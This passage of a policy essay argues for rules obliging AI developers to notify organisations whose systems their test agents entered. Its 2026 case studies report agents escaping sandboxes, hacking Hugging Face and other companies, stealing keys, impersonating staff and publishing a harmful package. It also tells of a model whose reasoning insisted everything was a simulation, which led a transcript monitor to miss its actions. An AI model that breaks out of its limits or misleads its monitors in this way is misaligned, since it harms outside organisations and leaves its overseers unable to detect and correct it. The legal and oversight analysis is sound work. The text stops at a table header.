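Any of these schemes would be more useful to affected organisations if developers also had to report whether they had told them, on what date, and, if not, why not. Officials would not have to remember to ask, and they would have a reason to follow up if a developer had not yet told an organisation.

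### Objections and replies

The authorities may not know enough about AI to use the reports they receive. Cal OES is an emergency agency, and The Next Web reports that the EU's enforcement unit has 36 people. Arnold and Llerena accept that states often lack the resources and expertise for national-security questions. They would have states share reports with the federal government and use outside auditors for detailed fact-finding. Agencies can also hire experts, and one of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined Cal OES. Some of the work requires very little knowledge of AI, such as checking whether a developer has warned a bicycle shop about a stolen password.

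Restrictions on sharing are harder to dismiss, because a report doesn't help the affected organisation if the authority can't pass it on. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws limit what agencies may do with companies' assessments of their internal AI use, even when the federal government could act on them. The EU is less restrictive, since Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. But these are all ways for governments to share information with each other. Legislators would have to add a separate permission, or preferably a duty, to pass the relevant facts to the affected organisation. This need not expose trade secrets, because the organisation mainly needs practical details, such as which password to change, rather than an account of how the model works.

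Compliance cost is a weak objection to the present state laws, which require little more than a date and a short description. Much of the expense probably comes from deciding whether an incident must be reported, so a broader but clearer definition might save some legal fees. For fuller reports, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice first and the details after they have dealt with the incident. They would also allow longer deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and periodic reports instead of individual ones.

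A regulator that wants to learn about risk can wait until the end of the quarter to read about a stolen password, but the bicycle firm needs to change it today. Relaxed deadlines for reports to an authority are therefore acceptable only if the developer has a separate duty to notify affected organisations directly and sooner.

The most serious objection is that a developer that must report whatever it discovers can avoid reports by looking less carefully. Anthropic searched its old test runs without any legal obligation, and the search brought it bad publicity and questions from Brussels. Another company might conclude that it is safer not to look. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger when a duty to report depends on a risk assessment that the company is free to skip or do badly. They recommend minimum standards for the assessments, and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports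 so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would also help, because companies could no longer avoid reports by choosing not to look.

However, if reports are anonymous, officials won't know which developer or victim is involved, so they cannot check that anyone has told the victim. It would be better to keep the names in the report and limit how the authority can use it against the developer. The Commission has gone a little way towards this by making clear, according to act legal, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a developer's compliance department, but it will reassure its litigators less, because an affected organisation that sues will want to see the report.

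## The case for voluntary notice backed by liability

An affected organisation may be able to sue a developer even if no regulator has received a report. On one view, this makes new notice rules unnecessary, because developers would warn outsiders out of self-interest and the courts would handle claims for any damage they caused.

### What developers did without a clear duty

The 2026 incidents give this view some support. Anthropic searched its old tests, found three break-ins and wrote to all three organisations within days, although no law clearly required this. Several developers told India's cybersecurity agency about intrusions that none of the victims had noticed. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, says there is "no duty currently for frontier AI companies to disclose"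 such events. That is too broad for the EU, but it is close to the truth about notice to victims, which several developers gave anyway.

Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a law firm's commentary, praises OpenAI's decision to publish and its work with Hugging Face, but does not oppose a notice rule. The Trump administration comes closer to the voluntary view. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI executives signed a White House commitment to certain safety values in late September. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

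Candour can also benefit the developer. Klonick (2026) recounts in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked the OpenAI team after learning whose agents had broken in, and that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme offering its models for defence. In her view, OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement". Developers sell to businesses that trust them with confidential data, so getting caught hiding a break-in could harm them far more than admitting to one.

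Notice rules give developers a reason to leave old logs unread, and they might also discourage testing. Klonick adds that regulation is hard to replace once everyone has adapted to it, citing website cookie notices as an example. She is arguing against a legally required "kill switch" for AI models, and she supports mandatory incident reporting. But if next year's incidents look different, a notice law drafted around the Hugging Face case could also be hard to replace.

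### The price of speaking first

Disclosure also brought scrutiny that a silent company would have escaped. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Senator Josh Hawley later opened an investigation (*Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*, Washington Examiner). Law firms began publishing alerts on whether OpenAI and Anthropic had broken criminal law.

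The record of voluntary notice is hard to interpret because it includes only companies that gave notice. Salib calls the Hugging Face hack "the most severe one of the ones we know about".

The Hugging Face case is weak evidence for the voluntary view. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and found the name of an OpenAI server, so it would probably have identified the intruder before long. Salib recalls that Hugging Face approached OpenAI, though according to OpenAI's chronology, OpenAI made contact first. Anthropic's notices are better evidence, since the first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. But Anthropic began searching only because OpenAI had disclosed its incident publicly, which OpenAI did after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

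The reward for candour also depends on who the victim is. Much of the AI industry uses Hugging Face, so its public thanks were worth much more than the gratitude of an eleven-person bicycle firm. Even a government doesn't always get prompt notice. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare statistics portal.

OpenAI itself wrote to congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

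### Why computer-crime law fits badly

If reputation is not enough, the voluntary view depends on liability, and therefore on whether an affected organisation could win in court. Hacking law is the obvious place to look for a claim.

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. "Protected" covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Other offences under the Act require an intent to defraud, or an intent to cause damage by sending code. In the bicycle example, nobody at the developer or the evaluator intended to enter the firm's database or knew it existed. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert from August, that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

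They see a way round the problem in section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies when a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a developer may have been reckless if it switched off safeguards and left a skilled hacking model with a route to the internet. That is plausible, but recklessness in this offence relates only to the damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and a badly built sandbox doesn't prove intent.

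Cohen and colleagues also rely on the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting security flaws and guessing passwords. It spread much faster than he had expected and brought down machines at universities and military sites across the United States. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

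Cohen and colleagues say the Morris case shows that a person can be guilty even though a program did the damage without further direction. They are right, but Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, while the evaluator wanted its agent to enter only fictional ones. Their alert's other precedent, a lawsuit over a Porsche software update that had unintended effects, has the same limitation, because the carmaker meant to reach those cars.

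The Morris case also includes an early attempt at direct notice. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help.

British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must prove that a person intended to secure access to a program or data and knew that the access was unauthorised. The person need not have had a particular computer in mind, so never having heard of the bicycle firm would not be a defence for the evaluator. But the evaluator believed that the agent could reach only the evaluator's own machines, so it did not know that the access was unauthorised. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that their act is unauthorised.

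The developer's legal position changes once somebody notices the intrusion. If an engineer sees on Saturday night that the agent is inside a real company's systems and lets it continue, the developer can hardly call Sunday's access unintended. Hacking law therefore gives developers a strong reason to stop a test, but no comparable reason to tell the victim.

The CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation bring a civil claim. The claimant must prove the violation, including intent, and must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include investigation costs. The same section rules out claims for the negligent design of software, and a developer would surely argue that a model is software.

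### Negligence and the duty to warn

Negligence does not require intent. The claimant has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than it should have, and caused a kind of damage for which courts award compensation. Carelessness may be the easiest of these to prove. OpenAI's responders knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of the package relay, and testing resumed two days later.

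Damage is harder to establish, because American and English courts are generally reluctant to compensate financial loss in negligence when nobody was injured and no physical property was damaged. Most of the bicycle firm's losses would be of this kind, such as a security consultant's bill and a few days of missed sales. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as between adviser and client, but the firm has no relationship with the developer or the evaluator.

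The common law also has a duty that closely resembles the one at issue here. Section 321 of the second edition of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, covers anyone who acts and later realises, or should realise, that the act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm. They must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if they had no reason to expect the risk when they acted. Section 39 of the third edition has a similar rule for people whose conduct creates a continuing risk. For example, if a lorry breaks down just beyond a bend, its driver must warn drivers coming up behind, even if the breakdown was nobody's fault.

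Apart from the word "physical", this describes the developer's position well. In Anthropic's January case, the model changed a system's settings to make access easier, so the owner faced a danger created by Anthropic's test every day it went without a warning. The bicycle firm's default password is a less clear case because the firm created that risk itself, but the agent created another risk when it copied the second password into a transcript.

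Physical harm, however, means injury to people or damage to land and tangible property, so copying customer records doesn't count. Deleting data is more debatable, since the data was stored on a physical disk. The duty to warn would probably apply if an agent had disabled hospital equipment, but it probably doesn't apply to the bicycle firm.

Courts could extend this duty. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, Roll Call reported. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes suits under existing law as one of the main routes to redress while federal legislation moves slowly. But a court can extend a duty only when somebody sues, and an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in won't sue. If an organisation did sue, the developer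 and the evaluator could each blame the other.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that day that they had introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it a day later as planned. It would amend the CFAA. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists its main provisions:

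- The operator of an agent would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- The developer of an agent would face the same liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent was able to hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers for hacking offences, including conspiracies and attempts.

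The developer's provision would remove much of the difficulty over intent. A developer that tests whether its model can hack could hardly deny knowing that it might, so the dispute would be over whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. The developer would presumably say that the sandbox was the safeguard. Hawley spoke of liability for "reckless" design, but the test 葉 describes is closer to negligence.

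The provisions might treat the parties to a test oddly. In the bicycle example, the evaluator runs the agent and is therefore presumably its operator, but would escape liability because it didn't know the machine had an internet connection. The developer could be liable under the lower "should have known" standard, even though the evaluator made the mistake.

The provisions that 葉 lists would neither require developers to give notice nor reward them for it. A developer would face the same test of liability whether or not it telephoned the bicycle firm on Sunday morning, though it might have more damage to pay for if it never called.

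Other proposals also focus on who can sue and for what. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would help outsiders sue AI developers. Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. According to LaCasse, he also recommended strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for serious physical injuries or deaths linked to such an attack. The bicycle firm might benefit from the right to sue but not from strict liability.

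### A notice is also an admission

Liability gives developers a reason to build better sandboxes, but its effect on notice is less certain. A developer that writes "our agent entered your database without permission at 2.14 on Sunday morning" gives the bicycle firm evidence for a lawsuit, and may also attract a prosecutor's attention. In June 2026 an executive order told the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers.

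Suppose that an honest notice would lead to a claim of $50,000, and that without one the affected firm has a one in ten chance of finding out who broke in. If the developer says nothing, its expected cost is $5,000. Silence would be more expensive than notice only if getting caught cost the developer more than $450,000 on top of the claim, whether in fines, punitive damages or lost customers. More generally, if the claim is *L* and the chance of discovery is *p*, the extra cost of getting caught has to exceed *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Doubling the liability for break-ins therefore doubles the extra cost needed to deter silence.

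Companies don't decide everything by calculations like this, and this one leaves out the benefits of a prompt warning. If the warning halved the damage, the extra cost would need to be only $200,000. A victim must also take reasonable steps to limit its losses, so after a clear notice the developer can refuse to pay for damage that the victim could have avoided by changing a password. But the result depends heavily on the chance of discovery, which in 2026 was apparently low for most affected organisations. Whistleblowers and outside reviewers can raise that chance, but they can't be relied on to find every case.

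Fear of liability may also make notices less useful. A lawyer reviewing the message to the bicycle firm has good reason to replace "copied 312 customer records" with "may have accessed certain information". Cohen and colleagues soundly advise companies to document the risks and approvals before reducing safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. But the same documents could help a claimant if the analysis was poor, unless legal privilege protects them.

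Courts could give developers a stronger reason to notify by making them liable for failing to warn, separately from any liability for the break-in itself. But this would amount to a duty to notify, and developers wouldn't know the deadline until the first judgment against one of them. Klonick treats liability and mandatory reporting as parts of the same programme, which makes more sense than choosing between them.

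### What the law requires of drivers

Drivers have faced a similar problem for much longer. After a collision, the person who knows most about it may have strong reasons to leave, including that identifying themselves may help to convict them. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver involved in an accident that injures someone or damages property to stop and give their name and address to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking. If they don't give these details, they must report the accident to the police as soon as reasonably practicable, and always within 24 hours.

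California also requires drivers to stop and identify themselves. A driver who hits a parked car and cannot find its owner must inform the police and leave a note giving their name and address and explaining what happened. The car's owner is in much the same position as the bicycle firm, which was closed for the night and would otherwise never learn who had been there.

In *California v. Byers* (1971), a driver was accused of overtaking unsafely and then failing to stop. He argued that the state could not punish him for withholding his name, because giving it might have incriminated him. The US Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. Four of the majority reasoned that the law was mainly meant to settle civil claims, that it applied to drivers in general and not to a group suspected of crime, and that giving a name is a neutral act. Justice Harlan thought the risk of incrimination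 was real, but he supplied the fifth vote because the state needed drivers to report themselves and demanded very little information.

A duty on developers could follow the same pattern. Regardless of fault, the developer would have to identify itself and state which system its agent had entered, and concealment would be a separate offence. The developer would not have to explain who had approved the test or why the sandbox had failed. A useful notice needs more than a name and address, because the affected organisation must know which passwords and data the agent took. But these facts describe what the agent did and reveal little about what anyone at the developer knew or intended.

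In the United States, self-incrimination is a smaller obstacle for AI companies than for drivers, because the Fifth Amendment privilege protects individuals but not corporations. It protects the independent researcher whose agent entered WorkOS, and it could also matter to executives, who Murphy says could go to prison under his bill. English law extends the privilege to companies.

The comparison is less helpful on enforcement. Cars have number plates and collisions often have witnesses, whereas Hugging Face, even with a capable security team, could not tell at first whose agent had attacked it. Drivers also usually have compulsory insurance, so admitting to a collision seldom ruins them, but Clyde & Co asks whether insurers will treat a model's intrusion as an ordinary cyber event.

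### Safe harbours for prompt notice

A safe harbour protects people from some legal consequences if they meet set conditions. For example, American pilots who unintentionally break a flight rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, unless the event was an accident or a crime. German data-protection law has an even closer parallel. When a company notifies a regulator or its customers of a data breach, the authorities cannot use the notification to fine the company unless the company consents.

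A safe harbour should protect developers who give notice without removing their liability for the conduct they report. Regulators could reduce penalties for a developer that reported promptly, and courts could refuse to accept the notice itself as proof of fault. The bicycle firm could still use the transcript to prove its case and recover what it spent on the investigation. Giving developers complete immunity in exchange for notice would leave victims to pay for the developers' mistakes.

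To qualify for protection, a developer should have to notify the affected organisation before that organisation or a journalist contacts it, send the facts needed for a repair, correct any errors and keep the evidence. Anthropic's July notices would have had a good claim to protection under these conditions, but OpenAI's late message to the Australian government would not.

Litigators would still object that a victim can learn from even an inadmissible notice which documents to request. They would be right, and a safe harbour cannot prevent this without withholding information the victim needs. Some developers would therefore still be better off financially saying nothing, unless concealment carried a separate penalty.

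## Which contacts call for notice, and when the clock starts

To obey a notice law or qualify for a safe harbour, a developer has to know which contacts with outsiders count and how long it has to report them. In 2026 agents' contacts ranged from scanning a web server to deleting a customer's account. Reporting every contact would send people too many messages, but a strict threshold would leave out cases in which a warning could have helped.

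### From scans to stolen data

**Scans.** For most of its roughly 9,000 targets, Anthropic's research model only ran a scan, which checked the services each machine offered to the internet. The owners of those machines could do almost nothing with a notice except block an address the agent no longer uses.

**Failed attempts.** Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed its site and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Notice of failed probing is rarely urgent, because the defences held. Notice of impersonation matters more, because the organisation can then warn anyone the impostor may have dealt with.

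**Heavy use of public pages.** Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, writing their queries and one user's access key into a publicly readable log. The university could have used a notice to correct its visitor statistics. The key's owner had a greater need for notice, because anyone who read the log could use the key until the owner replaced it.

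**Other people's passwords and keys.** In May, OpenAI's agents used exposed keys on Hugging Face that belonged to the site's users. OpenAI's technical report lists six of these keys on 26 May and describes relay programs that the agents set up through two accounts. With notice, the owners could have replaced the keys and deleted the programs.

A warning in May would also have given Hugging Face a reason to search its platform for other exposed keys. On 10 July, the day before the main break-in began, an agent found 14 working keys in a public dataset there and shared them with other agents. Hugging Face might still have missed those keys after a warning.

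In July, OpenAI's agents took full control of a container (a walled-off compartment in which a program runs) belonging to a Modal customer and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. According to Modal's technology chief in Axios' *Scoop*, the customer had left open an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code.

Modal's own platform was intact, so Modal had little to repair, but the customer could close the endpoint, wipe the container and save its logs for Hugging Face. The endpoint was open, but that is a weak argument that the developer needed no permission here. The customer presumably wanted people to submit code for a benchmark, and did not invite them to take over the container and attack another company from it.

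Fifteen systems that Claude had not chosen downloaded and ran its harmful package from PyPI during the hour or less that it was available. Notice would let their owners search for anything it left behind and replace any passwords stored on those machines. If Anthropic could not identify the owners, it could publish the package's name and the exact times it was available, so that anyone who installs Python packages could check.

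**Production data.** In the run Anthropic studied most closely from its worst case, Claude counted 433 users of a real company's app, downloaded their email addresses, found secrets among their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. The company could restore the account, warn its users and replace the secrets. It also had reason to check for other intruders, because Claude found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents left.

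### Three possible thresholds

Lawmakers could require notice of any unauthorised access, only of access that leaves a continuing risk, or only of proven harm. The table applies each threshold to the contacts above.

| Contact | Any unauthorised access | Access with a continuing risk | Proven harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of about 9,000 targets | No, except for the one break-in | No, except for the one break-in | No, except possibly for the one break-in |
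| Failed probing of Epoch AI's site | No | No | No |
| Exposed keys used on Hugging Face in May | Yes | Yes, until the owners replace the keys | Probably not |
| Modal customer's container | Yes | Yes, while the endpoint stays open | Doubtful |
| Package run on 15 systems | Yes, if running code counts as access | Yes, if the code took passwords or left anything behind | Only for the security company, on the public evidence |
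| Production data copied and deleted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring notice only after proven harm would fail the people the rule is meant to protect, because the developer seldom has the proof. Only the victim can find out what a stolen password opens. The rule would also not have required notice of the use of Hugging Face keys in May, when the owners could have dealt with the problem in minutes.

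Requiring notice only when a risk continues is more reasonable, since the recipient then still has something to fix. But the developer would have to judge the risk in a system it does not know, and it has an interest in finding none. Also, if an agent got into a system, the way in usually stays open until the owner closes it.

Material that agents leave behind is also a risk. In its August statement on outside testing, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a GitHub access token during the AISI tests. An agent running another developer's model had left the token there during the same round of tests, where anyone could find it, including criminals.

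Any unauthorised access is therefore the better trigger for notice, and how quickly the developer must give it should depend on the continuing risk. A password that still works justifies a telephone call the same day. If the owner has already fixed the vulnerability and replaced the passwords, a letter within the ordinary deadline is enough.

The definition of "access" should include using somebody else's password or key, running code on their machine, and getting past a restriction, even if the password was public or the restriction was weak. It should exclude scans, failed attempts and ordinary reading of public pages. Developers should also give notice when an agent deceives a person, as AISI's agents did, or exposes somebody's key, as happened at Vanderbilt, even if no access was involved.

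The German wiki is harder to classify, because anyone may edit it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports a similar problem with the EU code of practice, whose categories of security breach and serious harm fit the case badly. But an earlier Fortune (2026) article reports that moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and that one agent then posted a workaround on a backup page. Once an owner starts removing an agent's work, any further activity by the agent should count as unauthorised. A notice would have helped the moderators by telling them whom to ask to stop the agents.

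A public record of failed attempts can reveal a pattern without requiring developers to notify every website owner. For example, Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public collection of agent activity on the internet, includes a volunteer's report of agents that tried to get past registration and bot checks on websites during benchmark runs. The report did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

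This threshold should not produce an unmanageable number of notices. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These notices seem to have covered more than break-ins, since the company says in IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) that some models "used internet access in unintended ways". Sending a hundred notices is a lot of work, but a company of OpenAI's size can do it. Notifying the owner of every target in Anthropic's 9,000-target scan would have taken about ninety times as many.

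### What it means to be aware

The 72-hour deadline in European data-protection law starts when a company becomes aware of a breach, meaning it is reasonably certain that one has happened. A company does not count as aware during the short investigation that regulators allow, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) require it to start that investigation promptly.

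A company can be aware of a breach before it knows all the details. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company loses a USB stick holding unencrypted data. It may never learn whether a stranger read the data, but it is aware as soon as it realises that the stick is gone. In a commentary on related EDPB guidance, the law firm Wyrick warns that a company probably can't gain time by investigating and assessing the risk first.

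The definition is still open to dispute. In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, a reply to the EDPB's consultation, Tavares calls "aware" "a bit vague". He asks how long a "short" investigation may last, and whether a company has to prove when it became aware or can simply state a date.

A developer would count as aware once it was reasonably certain that an agent had acted on a system outside the test. It would not need to know what the agent had read or the name of the system's owner.

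When the clock starts also depends on whose knowledge counts inside a company. At OpenAI, an internal team saw disallowed internet access in May, and on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June. Yet in early July, according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response still had not recognised the significance of the agents' message board. If only leaders' knowledge counts, a company can delay the start of the clock by failing to pass reports up to them. It would be better to count the knowledge of anyone whose job includes running or monitoring the test.

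A company can also misclassify an incident. After the wiki episode, OpenAI said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", SiliconANGLE reported. The Hugging Face break-in went through a conventional security response, but the wiki activity did not. A legal definition of awareness should therefore depend on what staff knew had happened to an outside system, however the company classified it.

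Outsiders can sometimes estimate when a developer noticed its agents' activity. The researchers who studied the wiki found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. That suggests somebody at the company had noticed by then, although it does not show how senior they were. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

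### Four starting points and two cases

The starting point of a notice deadline matters more than its length. The deadline could run from the event, the first internal alert, reasonable suspicion that an agent has reached an outside system, or confirmed identification of the affected organisation.

Anthropic found its first suspicious transcripts on Thursday 23 July. Identification followed on Friday and notices on Monday, about three months after its earliest incident in April. OpenAI's agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the relevant alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and the company contacted Hugging Face on 20 July but has not published the time.

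The table tests both companies against deadlines from existing rules: 24 hours, 72 hours, 5 days and 15 days. It assumes that Anthropic knew the organisations' names by the end of Friday.

| Clock starts at | Anthropic's July notices | OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 88 to 117 days for the earliest incident: misses all four | 9 days: meets 15 days only |
| First internal alert | 4 days: meets 5 and 15 days, misses 24 and 72 hours | 12 to 36 hours: meets all but possibly the 24-hour deadline |
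| Reasonable suspicion | 3 or 4 days: meets 5 and 15 days, misses 24 hours, may miss 72 | Same day, if suspicion began on 20 July: meets all four |
| Identification of the organisation | 3 days: meets 5 and 15 days, misses 24 hours, may miss 72 | Same day: meets all four |

"Three days" could mean more or less than 72 hours, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have met a 72-hour deadline. It would have taken 66 hours if it identified the organisations at 4 pm on Friday and wrote to them at 10 am on Monday, but 80 hours if it identified them at 9 am on Friday and wrote at 5 pm on Monday. The notices also had to arrive, and one of the organisations was hard to reach. A fair rule would set a deadline for the first serious attempt to make contact and require the developer to keep trying.

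How OpenAI fares depends on the date of reasonable suspicion, and 20 July is the date most favourable to it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI already knew that its own agents had taken over the package relay earlier that month, so perhaps somebody should have checked whether the agent was OpenAI's. If suspicion should have begun on 16 July, the notice came about four days later and missed the 72-hour deadline. But OpenAI had rebuilt the relay and may have believed that this solved the problem, so choosing 16 July arguably relies on hindsight.

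For the May activity on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have been nearly two months late or not late at all, depending on what starts the clock. If the internal team's observation counts as an alert, the clock started around 26 May, and even the July contact came 55 days later. If the clock starts only once OpenAI has confirmed Hugging Face as the organisation affected, it may not have started until OpenAI investigated the July break-in.

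Each starting point has a cost:

- Starting from the event is best for the affected organisation, but a careful developer could miss the deadline before it had any way of knowing about the incident.
- An alert may be false, or may concern something else, as OpenAI's alert on 27 June did. Developers might also make their monitors less sensitive to avoid starting the clock.
- Starting from identification would leave a developer that has only an IP address with no deadline for finding out whose it is.

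Reasonable suspicion is the best of the four triggers. It starts the clock while the developer is still tracing the system's owner, which gives the developer a reason to call the cloud company on the first day. It also allows time to dismiss a false alarm.

### The reward for not looking

An affected organisation has to wait for the developer to discover the contact and then to give notice. Any deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of the contact limits only the second wait.

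In Anthropic's earliest case, Anthropic took three days to notify the affected company after discovering the contact, out of a total delay of at least 88 days, or about 3 per cent. Cutting the notice deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have informed that company at most two days sooner. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about eight days to discover the contact and one more to give notice.

The deadline can also penalise the more careful developer. Suppose one developer reads every transcript, finds a break-in the next morning and takes four days to write to the bicycle firm, missing a 72-hour deadline. Another developer reads no transcripts and never becomes aware of a break-in, so it never misses a deadline, even though its victims are never told.

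European law requires companies to be able to detect breaches of the data they hold. That duty is meant to protect that data, and it does not clearly require a developer to look for damage its agents have done elsewhere. A notice rule for developers would need its own duty to look for such damage. It could require them to monitor tests as they run, review the records afterwards, keep those records, or do all three.

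### What developers have promised since

Both companies have promised substantial live monitoring. OpenAI is extending its monitors, which examine a model's reasoning and actions, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

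Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an agent, ends the task and alerts a person if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor them continuously.

A duty to "monitor" would not be enough on its own, because some monitors are easy to mislead. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the July cases, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the harmful package. Claude insisted in its written reasoning that everything was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1 per cent of Claude's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

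A legal duty should include records that the model doesn't write, such as network logs. In a test meant to be sealed, any successful connection to an outside machine is a reason to investigate. Tests with deliberate internet access are harder to monitor because most connections are legitimate. AISI caught its agents through unusual data transfers.

Reviewing only a sample of the transcripts, as Anthropic generally did before July, would miss many incidents. Its July search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. A developer that reviews a random 10 per cent of its runs has a 10 per cent chance of catching an incident confined to one run. For an incident spread over four runs, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Developers need to screen every run automatically and have a person review the suspicious ones.

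That is feasible, though slow when a backlog has built up. In Anthropic's second search, an automated filter left Claude only about 2 per cent of the transcripts to review. OpenAI is working through about 50 petabytes of data and has said this could take months. Screening each test as it ends would spread the work over time and find break-ins while the affected organisations could still use the warning.

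Record-keeping has received less attention. Robinson (2026), who runs a publication on legal evidence and data, asks whether a company's logs would still exist when somebody needed them to reconstruct an incident. He advises companies to decide in advance how long to keep agent logs and who is responsible for them. American court rules let judges penalise a company for losing electronic evidence that it should have preserved, but the duty to preserve it generally begins only when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A developer that routinely deletes transcripts before anyone reads them may never have reason to expect one.

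If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 90 days, it would have lost any from before 25 April by the time it identified its three incidents, and the records of the January case would have been gone long before August. The practices it now asks of evaluators cover isolation, advance checks, clear limits and live monitoring, but not how long to keep logs. A year would be a sensible minimum for keeping them. Developers should also record the alerts they dismiss, with the reason and the name of whoever decided, so that an investigator can later check when suspicion became reasonable.

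OpenAI's promises are weakest on notice. Its new protocol will set out who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate", but the technical report gives no deadline for notice and no criteria for when it is appropriate. The planned triggers for escalation include bypassing a third party's security controls. Somebody could argue that the agents on Hugging Face in May did not bypass any, because they used working keys they had found in public.

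Lawmakers could close the gap by adding a second date on which the clock can start. The developer would have to give notice within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting a break-in, and would count as aware of it seven days after the test ended if a competent review would have revealed it by then. The seven days are a guess at how long a review takes, and a regulator could adjust them. Under this rule, the company whose systems Claude entered in April should have been notified by about 10 May, eleven weeks before Anthropic wrote to it.

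## Who should tell the affected organisation

A deadline for notifying the affected organisation has to apply to a specific party. In most of the 2026 incidents, at least two organisations could have sent the notice, and sometimes four could have: the developer, the evaluator, an intermediary and a public body.

This question predates AI agents. *S 6.65 Notification of parties affected by security incidents*, an entry in Germany's IT-Grundschutz security catalogue, includes a check on whether an organisation has specified who will inform third parties about an incident. In its example, a virus spreads through email attachments, and the infected organisation should warn everyone it has exchanged data with since the virus appeared. This makes the source of the incident responsible for the warning, but an incident during a test often has two sources.

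In October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. It lists coordination with affected parties separately from notifying the government and informing the public. The practices are meant for both organisations that train agents and those that evaluate them, so the bicycle firm could hope to hear from either. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The bicycle firm certainly could not enforce the practices, because they are voluntary.

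### What each party knows

| Party | What it usually knows | What it usually lacks |
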